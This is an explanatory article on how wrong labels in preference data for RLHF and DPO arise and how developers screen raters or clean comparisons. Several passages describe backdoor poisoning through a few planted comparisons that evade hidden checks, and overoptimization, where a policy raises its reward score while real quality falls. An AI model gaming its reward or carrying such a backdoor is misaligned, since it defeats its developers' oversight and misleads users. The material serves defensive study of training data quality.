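# Cleaning Feedback Before Training Versus Making the Learner Robust to Bad Feedback

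## How feedback reaches a model and how it goes wrong

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant largely by training it on judgements of its answers. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some of these judgements are wrong. A rater may misread the question, click through without reading, or favour an answer that only looks thorough, and sometimes people corrupt the data on purpose. Developers can clean the feedback by screening, removing or correcting it before the model trains on it, or they can use a robust learner, which is a training procedure designed to give a good result even when some of the feedback is wrong. Both approaches are older than language models, because people who train classifiers have long had to deal with mislabelled examples. How well either approach works depends on the kind of mistake and on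 the stage of training at which it does harm.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man wants tips for his first ever date, at the beach. Suppose a rater reads the post and two summaries, and picks the summary that mentions this is his first date over the one that leaves it out. The post, the two summaries and the rater's choice make up one comparison. The team released more than 64,000 comparisons.

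The comparison then goes into the training of a reward model. This is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number, the score of a response. Call the two scores r1 and r2. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, converts their difference into the probability that a rater prefers response 1:

P(1 beats 2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

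Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For training, what counts is the margin m, the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the response labelled worse. The loss for one comparison is the logistic loss

L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the rater's actual choice. At a margin of 3 the loss is about 0.05, and at −3 it is about 3.05. The slope matters more than the value, since it sets how strongly a comparison moves the model's parameters. Its size is 1/(1 + e^m), so about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at −3. A comparison that the model orders the opposite way from the label therefore gets some twenty times the weight of one where model and label comfortably agree. This is what a developer wants when the label is right and the model is wrong. When the model is right and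 the label is wrong, the same arithmetic gives the mislabelled comparison the greatest influence.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the rater. The policy, which is the language model that people will eventually use, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the policy close to the starting model, training penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how much their output probabilities differ. The man's beach date affects the policy only by slightly changing the reward model, which also scores responses to every other prompt.

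Direct preference optimization, or DPO, takes a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the reward-plus-penalty objective has a known best policy: the starting model's probability for each response, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, where β is the weight of the penalty. Solving this for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in the difference. What remains is a margin that needs no reward model:

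m = β [log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))]

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and "better" and "worse" are the rater's labels. The DPO loss is L(m) with this margin, averaged over the comparisons, so DPO has the same weighting problem. A developer cannot simply drop the weighting, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without it could make the language model degenerate.

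Cleaning happens before training computes L(m). It can happen when choosing raters, when combining several raters' answers to one comparison into a single label, or once the file is finished. For the finished file, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) defines cleaning as identifying the unreliable comparisons, then either removing them or correcting their labels. A robust learner uses the file unchanged. It may replace L(m) with a different function, give some comparisons less weight in the average, or change the reward that the policy receives, for instance by combining the scores of several reward models. Plain DPO has no separate reward stage, so a robust version can change only the loss or the weights. The two approaches sometimes overlap. Giving a comparison zero weight has the same effect as deleting it, except that the training procedure can restore the weight later, when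 the model has improved.

### What counts as a wrong label, and how labels go wrong

Whether a label is wrong depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three such roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and then a wrong label is one the designers would have decided differently. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public, in which case a minority vote is not an error and deleting it would be a kind of disenfranchisement. Most work on noisy feedback implicitly assumes that raters either extend the designers' judgement or supply evidence about facts. That assumption is reasonable for summaries and arithmetic, but much less so for political or moral questions.

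Some of the answers raters give may not express any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people readily answered questions on which they held no opinion. In two feedback datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Cleaning the data this way changes what the model learns to call harmful, so it matters whether the inconsistent raters were careless or torn between answers.

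When a right answer exists, the simplest kind of failure is random error, where every label has the same chance ε, the noise rate, of being reversed. Theorists like this assumption because it is tractable. It is rarely exactly true, because people err more on some comparisons than on others, which makes the noise example-dependent. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) model one form of this by making a reversed label more likely as the two responses get closer in true quality. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate flipping probability for each comparison from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is to the model, and the size of the margin, on the theory that long or difficult text tires raters.

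Errors from careless and strategic raters depend on the rater rather than the text. *RE-PO*, a paper on robust training, lists varying expertise and low-effort or adversarial feedback among the sources of noise. A rater who clicks at random is wrong half the time on both easy and hard comparisons. A rater who pushes an agenda can be wrong nearly every time on one topic and careful on all others, which helps them pass quality checks. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change what the model learns, often to create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, such as an odd phrase. There can be very few poisoned comparisons, and the attacker has good reason to make them look normal.

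Shared errors are mistakes that most raters make in the same direction. In an early case at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained summarisers on 60,000 human judgements. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and raters preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters were using copied text as a quick check for accuracy, and that the models had learned to satisfy it. The effect of length is less clear. Stiennon and colleagues found that length differences explained about a third of the advantage of their largest feedback-trained model over its supervised counterpart. Longer summaries often do cover more, so part of that preference is sound, but the labels don't show which part.

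The last failure can occur even when every label is correct, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what the raters saw. As the policy changes, it writes other kinds of text, and the reward model scores some of it too highly. Ziegler and colleagues worried about this shift. On Reddit summaries, raters preferred a policy trained with fresh comparisons collected throughout training to one trained only on an initial batch 71% of the time. If training continues against a fixed reward model, the score keeps rising while real quality falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) and other papers call this overoptimization. Correcting every label in the original data would not rule it out, because the errors concern responses written after the raters had finished.

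### How much feedback is wrong

Most estimates start from how often two people agree. Coste and colleagues give 60 to 75% as the typical range in the early RLHF studies. The 60% comes from Ziegler and colleagues and isn't directly comparable with agreement on pairs, because it measures how often the researchers agreed with each other when choosing between four responses, where guessing gives 25%. Among studies that used pairs, Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their raters closely, reported 77% agreement between raters and researchers and 73% among the researchers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers did not select raters for agreement, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed on 69% of comparisons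 when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.5% when they judged safety alone, but on under 62% when they had to weigh both in a single verdict.

Newer figures are similar. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and science than on the arts. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), agreement on the persuasiveness of arguments was 56%, close to chance. People do not fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the pattern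 is consistent with example-dependent noise.

The rate at which raters disagree is different from the noise rate. If every comparison has a right answer and two raters err independently, each with probability ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 75% then corresponds to a noise rate of about 15%, and agreement of 60% to about 28%. The 68% just mentioned corresponds to exactly 20%. By this formula, Coste and colleagues set a fairly harsh test when they reversed 25% of labels to imitate human disagreement. The formula fails badly when raters share errors, though. Two raters who both mistake length for quality can agree on the wrong answer, so high agreement does not prove that the labels are good.

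The best-known measurement of the damage comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They collected published noise rates for labels from both people and models, which were mostly between 20 and 40%. Then, in a controlled experiment, they treated a large reward model's judgments as correct, corrupted them at rates from 5 to 50%, and used DPO to train a small language model of 770 million parameters on the result. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the uncorrupted reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the starting model's.

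Their headline result is that adding 10 percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Later papers, including one by Xu and colleagues, repeat this result but omit the range in which it holds. Losses of 20 to 30 points appeared only above 40% noise. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model beat its starting point more often than not, and training did harm only when the labels were completely random.

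Gao and colleagues also tested both cleaning the data and making the learner more robust. A heavier KL penalty and more dropout, two common ways of stopping a model from fitting its data too closely, did not help in general and sometimes hurt. Discarding comparisons whose two responses were close in quality helped consistently when the errors clustered on close pairs, even after removing more than half of the data. It did not help against random reversals, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. Their filter took its confidence from the same reward model that defined the truth, which no real project can do. They also concluded that the rate of noise matters and its type does not, but all three of their noise types were independent from one comparison to the next, unlike a preference for long answers that most raters share.

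### Ten thousand comparisons

A made-up dataset of 10,000 comparisons illustrates the differences. In each of the first three versions, 2,000 labels are wrong, a noise rate of 20%.

- Version (a): the wrong labels fall at random.
- Version (b): a few raters produced all of them.
- Version (c): every wrong label favours the longer answer.
- Version (d): only 50 comparisons are bad, and an attacker planted them to create a backdoor.

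Random errors largely cancel. If 80% of the labels in a group of similar comparisons are right, the average logistic loss is lowest when the truly better response scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, higher than the other. Clean labels would keep widening that gap, but a gap of 1.4 still puts the responses in the right order. Im and Li prove more generally, for DPO and related losses, that with well-separated data and enough comparisons, the error on new cases stays close to zero until the noise rate nears one half. Random errors do more harm when responses are hard to tell apart, or when a large model trains for so long that it memorises individual wrong labels.

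Version (b) has the same noise rate, but the errors come from particular raters. If those raters clicked at random, about half of their labels were right by luck, so 2,000 wrong labels imply about 4,000 labels from them. Throwing out all 4,000 loses no useful information, because random labels are uninformative even when they are correct. This only works if somebody recorded who labelled what.

For version (c), suppose the longer answer is truly better in half of the comparisons. The labels then favour it in 7,000 cases out of 10,000, so a reward model that only counted words would match 70% of the labels. With the random errors of version (a), counting words would match only about 50%. More data of the same kind does not help, because each new batch has the same bias towards longer answers. The policy, which trains against the reward model, can easily raise its score by writing longer answers.

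The 50 planted comparisons in version (d) make up half a percent of the data, well below the error rate of even careful raters, so they would barely change average accuracy. But if no other comparisons contain the attacker's cue, every label on prompts with that cue is bad, with no correct labels to offset them.

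## Screening the people who give feedback

In version (b) of the example dataset, a developer who knows which raters clicked at random can delete their labels without losing useful information. Identifying those raters is the hard part. Developers test people before hiring them, hide checks among the ordinary work, and compare raters with one another. These methods assess raters rather than individual labels, so they work best when a few people make most of the errors.

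### Tests, hidden checks and pay

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI screened the people who gave feedback for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI found candidates through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and were expected to agree with the researchers' own answers 75% of the time. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and were expected to average 6. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire on demographic criteria. Both cutoffs were soft, and the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice.

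The answer key was the researchers' own opinion, so this test favours both careful readers and people who think like OpenAI's staff, and it can't separate the two. The right answer also depended on the instructions. OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same careful person could correctly give opposite labels to the same pair.

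According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, screening usually means keeping the raters who agree with experts, but agreement can stay low even after this step. People are also at their most careful during an entry test, so their results don't reliably predict how well they will judge after a thousand comparisons.

Developers can check raters during the work by mixing in golden questions, whose answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that these should have clear answers and look like the other questions, because a wrong answer to a toss-up isn't evidence of carelessness, and raters who can spot the checks need only be careful on those. The team selected the comparisons on which a reward model had the highest confidence. On most of six preference datasets, the model agreed with the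 human labels on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. The team then tested these questions with 90 raters on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid study participants, against ordinary attention checks that tell people which option to click. Raters who got every model-selected question right labelled the remaining comparisons more accurately than raters who missed one, and the gap was wider than with the attention checks.

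Ten golden questions with a pass mark of eight are enough to catch most raters who answer at random. Someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, while someone who is right 95% of the time passes in 99% of cases. But golden questions are easy by design, so a rater who handles the clear cases well and puts little effort into the hard ones will also pass. If a reward model picked the questions, the answer key may share its biases.

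Little public information exists about how companies now screen raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at Meta, describes inspection by experts as the industry's standard method and explains why it works badly for preferences. In the paper's model, a rater pays attention to some share of the comparisons and picks at random on the rest. If people, including the expert, split 70 to 30 on every comparison, a fully attentive rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who pays attention to only 80% of comparisons agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling those two raters apart takes thousands of inspected labels. For three of four real preference datasets, the paper calculates that a company would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater, even under generous assumptions. A company that can afford that much inspection could have the experts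 do the labelling instead.

They recommend showing raters some comparisons twice. If attentive people always repeated their choices, the fully attentive rater would repeat 100% of them and the less attentive one 90%, a gap that is much easier to detect. But attentive people sometimes change their answers, and if the 68% consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is the best an attentive rater can do, the gap shrinks to under 4 points.

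Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. This is fairly cheap, since repeating 5% of the items on a $5,000 job costs about $250. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough, but with 20 repeats, a measured consistency of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. That is precise enough to identify a rater who clicks at random, but not much use for finding one who is slightly careless. Repeats also can't catch a rater who always picks the longer response, because that rater's answers are perfectly consistent.

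A developer can also send the same comparison to several raters and flag those who often differ from the majority. This needs no answer key, but it wrongly flags a careful rater whose colleagues are careless.

A rater who fails a check can lose a bonus or the job. The simplest scheme pays a base rate plus a fixed bonus for passing, which encourages raters to do just enough to pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this with an ideal in which the company sees everyone's effort directly. With a fixed bonus, four times as many checks reduce the shortfall from that ideal by a little more than half. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, the same increase in checks reduces the shortfall by three quarters. Both results assume that raters choose their effort by calculating what it will earn them, and neither scheme helps if the check measures the wrong thing.

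### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard way of combining raters of unequal quality in 1979. Take three raters and one comparison. The first is right 90% of the time and says that response A is better. The other two are right 60% of the time and say B. If neither response had an advantage beforehand and the raters err independently, the first rater's vote multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each of the other votes multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The result is

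9 × (2/3)² = 4

so the odds are 4 to 1 that A is better, although the majority said B. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) presents the same calculation as a weighted vote that adds up logarithms. The first rater's vote has a weight of log 9, about 2.2, and the others have log 1.5, about 0.4 each. It would take six of the weaker raters to outvote the strong one.

Nobody knows these accuracies in advance, so the method estimates them together with the answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people's facial expressions, sets out the loop:

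1. Estimate the most likely answer to each item from the raters' votes.
2. Compute each rater's error rate against those answers.
3. Recompute the answers, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates settle.

This may look circular, but agreement rates really do contain the information. For a rater with accuracy p, let a = 2p − 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Two independent raters agree with probability (1 + a₁a₂)/2. In the example, a is 0.8 for the first rater and 0.2 for the other two, so the first agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 52% of the time. A developer who sees only those three percentages can work backwards. The products of the a's are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so the first rater's a² is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which gives a = 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%. (The solution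 a = −0.8 fits equally well, so the developer has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance.)

The simplest version gives each rater a single accuracy. The full method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true answer. When raters compare responses, the matrix can reveal a rater who favours whichever response appears first. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full method often overfits small datasets.

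*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested three, five and seven simulated votes per item, some of them from adversarial raters, and found Dawid–Skene 6 to 7 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. Without the adversaries, the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. With three votes, a simpler rule that weighted raters by how well they matched the consensus did no better than the majority vote, probably because each rater's own vote was a third of the consensus. However, the simulation drew every vote independently, an assumption of Dawid–Skene that real raters often violate.

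*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the method to preference comparisons. It averages the correct-answer entries of each rater's confusion matrix into a reliability score and drops comparisons whose most likely verdict is a tie. The paper argues that the method doesn't unfairly penalize raters who happened to get many ambiguous comparisons, because it estimates reliability and answers jointly. That seems optimistic, because plain Dawid–Skene has no term for difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension, GLAD, that does. GLAD sets the probability of a correct label to σ(αβ), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. All these methods need several labels for at least some comparisons, so a developer with a fixed budget can cover fewer prompts.

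### Raters who secretly ask a language model

The independence assumption fails badly when raters copy from the same source. Suppose the two weaker raters in the example paste every comparison into the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time, and their answers match 95% of the time. Each still agrees with the careful rater 58% of the time. The same calculation as before estimates the copyists' accuracy at 97% and the careful rater's at 58%, so the method gives much more weight to the chatbot's answers than to the careful rater's.

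It is unclear how often this happens with comparisons, because the available figures concern written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed language-model use. Nine respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. The paper also cites one estimate that 30 to 40% of crowd workers use language models to produce text, and another study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

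The 44 researchers who detected the practice most often noticed its writing style or suspiciously fast work, each mentioned by 64%. A comparison is a single click, so it has no writing style to check, and a worker who cheats can avoid looking too fast by waiting before clicking. Common precautions were warnings and attention checks, but a current language model can pass an attention check. After detecting the practice, 39% of the researchers rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers, and 30% took no action against anyone.

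Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check for feedback given as clicks. The developer asks a language model the same questions and gives raters credit only for agreement that the model's answers don't explain. To score a rater, the developer takes two questions that the model answered the same way. The rater gains a point for matching a colleague on the same question and loses one if their answer to the first question matches the colleague's answer to the second. Two people who copy the model match in both cases, so their points cancel. People who read the responses share information the model lacks, so they match more often on the same question than across the two.

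In tests on two datasets of subjective labels and five language models, careful human answers kept more of this extra agreement than copied ones did, as long as the developer queried the same model as the cheaters. Some correlation between copied answers usually remained, so the method is not generally guaranteed to work against people who form their own view first and then blend it with the model's. Zhang and colleagues accept that language models are sometimes more accurate than human raters, but the objection to copying is that a developer who pays for human preferences gets a second copy of a model's opinions instead.

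### When disagreement is information

Dawid–Skene also assumes that every question has a right answer. Suppose 70% of raters hold one view on political questions and 30% hold another, and everyone answers honestly. The method can explain the minority's answers only as errors, so it gives those raters low accuracy scores and discounts their votes on every other subject too. An agreement test at hiring can exclude the same people before they have labelled anything.

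The loss shows up in the reward model. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt reply and 40 a gentle one, training on all the labels gives the blunt reply a lead of log(60/40), about 0.4, which is a mild preference. If the developer first replaces all 100 labels with the majority choice, nothing in the data stops that lead from growing, and the policy learns that bluntness is simply better. Raters may also understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so asking them the same question again won't reveal the difference.

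Still, some answers contain no opinion worth keeping. The team proposes four tests of whether an answer reflects a real preference: asking again later, rewording the item, changing the order, and comparing answers to related items. They looked for contradictions in PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of near-identical items as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by 15 points or more. This happened in 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a reworded version 0.

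PluriHarms reports that dropping inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but both figures may overstate the effect. In its detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the mean ratings of the steadier half of raters, who judged prompts more harmful, and the less steady half. Dropping the less steady half would move the overall mean by only about half that gap. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the steadier half voted and on 11 when only the less steady half did. Those 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the reported figure may combine the two experiments. If so, dropping the inconsistent raters alone reversed the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

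It is hard to tell whether the filter removed noise or a point of view. Less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings on average (the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65), and Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency is more than symmetric noise. But carelessness could produce the same pattern, because random clicks on a 100-point scale average 50, which looks lenient on prompts that attentive people rate at 70.

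The filter's measure of inconsistency can also flag raters who never contradict themselves. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of that rater's items, so someone who finds some privacy prompts harmless and others serious can appear inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which is evidence against the filter having removed one identifiable group, but views about harm need not follow demographics. The paper leaves open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Contradicting oneself on the same item is a much better reason for removal than disagreeing with other people or using a wide range of scores.

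### Raters who misreport on purpose

A rater who wants to steer the model can pass every consistency test, because a false preference is as easy to repeat as a true one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose responses have two features, and rater 1 cares only about the first while rater 2 cares only about the second. Response a contains half a unit of each feature, and response b contains three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both raters are honest, response a has a total value of 1 and response b has 0.75, so the policy learns to write a. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the apparent total for response a falls to 0.5 while that for response b stays at 0.75, so the policy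 learns to write b. Rater 1's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that maximises average benefit.

Their remedy changes the learner and leaves the data alone. It fits a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons, with a margin of uncertainty, and takes the median weight for each feature across raters. It then picks the policy that performs best under the most pessimistic median the uncertainty allows. If three raters report weights of 1, 1 and −10 for a feature, the average is about −2.7, but the median stays at 1 however far the third rater exaggerates.

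The guarantee is approximate. A rater's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Quadrupling n halves this bound. The bound also depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the policy might do.

Using the median may produce a policy that serves people less well, even if everyone is honest. If three sincere raters give a feature weights of 0, 0 and 9, the median is 0, and the third rater's strong preference has no effect. With k raters, the loss relative to the best policy is bounded by a term that shrinks as √(d/k) and another that grows as k√(d/n), so adding raters helps only if each of them labels enough comparisons. The loss can be far larger under a rule that makes lying completely pointless. Any such rule can do k times worse than the best policy, because a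 classic theorem about voting leaves only rules that let one person decide or that restrict the choice to two fixed options. The approximate rule avoids this limit only by assuming that the policy can adjust every feature independently. All of the results also assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler than a reward model built on a language model.

### Screening the ten thousand comparisons

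In version (a), where 2,000 wrong labels fall at random, every rater is wrong about 20% of the time and nobody stands out. Removing any rater discards about four correct labels for each wrong one. Collecting three independent labels per comparison and taking the majority would cut the error rate to about 10%, at three times the cost.

Version (b) is the best case for screening. Ten golden questions with a pass mark of eight would catch about 95% of the random clickers. If the developer catches them all, the remaining 6,000 labels are correct.

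Version (c), in which every wrong label favours the longer answer, passes most checks. Raters who all prefer longer answers agree with themselves and with each other, so Dawid–Skene rates them as more reliable. Golden questions in which the shorter answer is clearly right do expose the bias. If the longer answer is truly better half the time, the labels are wrong on 40% of the comparisons where the shorter answer is better and on none of the others. But if nearly everyone fails those questions, replacing raters won't help much, and the developer probably needs better instructions.

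The attacker in version (d) can look like a very good rater. Someone who labels 500 comparisons carefully except for the 50 planted ones is right 90% of the time, which is better than many honest raters, and none of the hidden checks contains the attacker's cue. Having several raters label the same comparison offers some protection, since two honest raters can outvote a planted label. This protection fails if the attacker controls several accounts or changes the file after the raters have finished.

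## Finding and removing mislabelled comparisons

Even careful raters mislabel some comparisons, and screening raters does little about errors that everyone makes at the same rate. A developer can instead check the labels directly, usually by having a model predict each one and flagging those to which the model assigns a low probability. People who train classifiers developed this method first and have also checked how many flagged labels were wrong.

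### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a procedure that works with any classifier. Suppose a developer has 1,000 product reviews, 600 labelled positive and 400 labelled negative. The developer splits them into four parts, trains a classifier on three and records its predictions for the fourth. Repeating this for each part gives every review a prediction from a classifier that never saw its label. A classifier trained on a wrong label might memorise it and then predict the same wrong label.

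The next step sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives that class across all examples labelled with it. If the thresholds are 0.8 for positive and 0.7 for negative, a review counts as probably positive when the classifier gives positive a probability of at least 0.8, and as probably negative when it gives negative at least 0.7. Some reviews reach neither threshold.

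| | Probably positive | Probably negative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive (600) | 396 | 54 | 150 |
| Labelled negative (400) | 15 | 285 | 100 |

The simplest way to prune is to delete the 69 reviews whose label differs from their probable class. Alternatively, the developer can leave out the last column and scale each row up to its full total, which gives an estimate of 72 wrong positive labels and 20 wrong negative ones, about 9% of the data. The developer then deletes that many reviews from each group, starting with those whose labels are least probable. More of the truly negative reviews were mislabelled and deleted, so the remaining negative reviews get about 19% extra weight in training and the positive ones get about 4%.

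Separate thresholds matter because classifiers are often more confident about some classes than others. If nearly all reviews are positive, a classifier might give even a plainly negative review only a 40% chance of being negative. A rule that compared the label with the most probable class would flag that review as mislabelled if it were labelled negative. With separate thresholds, the threshold for the negative class would also be low, so the review could meet it.

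The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. People may mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs, but every leopard must be equally likely to be mislabelled. Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on errors of this kind by changing 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. An ordinary network trained on those labels classified 60% of test images correctly, and one trained after cleaning classified 87% correctly. The best of the six robust learners in the comparison reached 76%. With 70% of labels wrong, no method classified more than 42% of test images correctly.

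Cleaning also removed many correct labels. At 20% noise, the method found 86% of the wrong labels, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. Out of 50,000 training images, that means deleting roughly 8,600 wrong labels and 4,200 correct ones.

Outside such experiments, classifiers also make mistakes on examples that are hard but correctly labelled. In a set of Amazon reviews, the method flagged the one-star review "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b" as a probable top rating, because the classifier averaged word meanings and could not recognise sarcasm. It deleted about 250,000 of a million reviews, although a later estimate was that around 4% of the labels were wrong. The best accuracy on held-out reviews still rose from 86% to 90%, so deleting hard or ambiguous examples can evidently help even when their labels are right.

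Errors are also hard to find in rare classes. Using a separate threshold for each class corrects for a classifier that consistently gives a rare class low probabilities. But if a class has only twenty examples, its threshold is an average of twenty probabilities, some of which may belong to mislabelled examples. The classifier has also seen too few members of the class to distinguish an unusual one from an error.

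### What people found when they checked the flags

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers thought it fitted. By this standard, on average, 51% of the flagged labels and at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. The overall error rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

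The flags were least reliable where labels were already good. On CIFAR-10's test set, the workers found only 54 errors among 275 flagged labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors confident learning finds and those people recognise.

Confident learning also missed most of the errors. Experts reviewed 1,934 photos from the large ImageNet collection and judged 41% of the flagged labels wrong, compared with 16% of the others. The method had flagged only 11% of the images, so at these rates it caught about a quarter of the errors. In more than half of the missed errors, two labels applied to the photo, so the given label was incomplete rather than false.

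Large models can also learn the errors. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models on the test images whose labels the workers had corrected. The model that ranked first by the original labels ranked 29th by the corrected ones. If a detector has learned a common mistake, its prediction matches the mistaken label, so it doesn't flag it.

### Three detectors for comparisons

A comparison has only two possible labels, and the order of the responses is usually arbitrary, so a table of given labels against probable labels would contain only one useful number, the noise rate. Detectors for comparisons instead use the margin m, which is negative when a reward model scores the response labelled worse above the one labelled better.

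The reward gap is the margin averaged over several reward models trained on the dataset being inspected. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH, the comparisons that Anthropic released with its 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants. The models differed only in the order of their training data. The average margin was below zero for about 25% of the comparisons. It was almost exactly zero for a comparison in which both replies to a request for a running routine only asked what kind of running or programme the user wanted.

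Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 relabel held-out comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 96% of the 500 comparisons with the highest gaps, 54% of those with gaps near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. They also sorted the training data by gap, divided it into tenths and trained a reward model on each. On held-out comparisons, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing, and the rest did much better.

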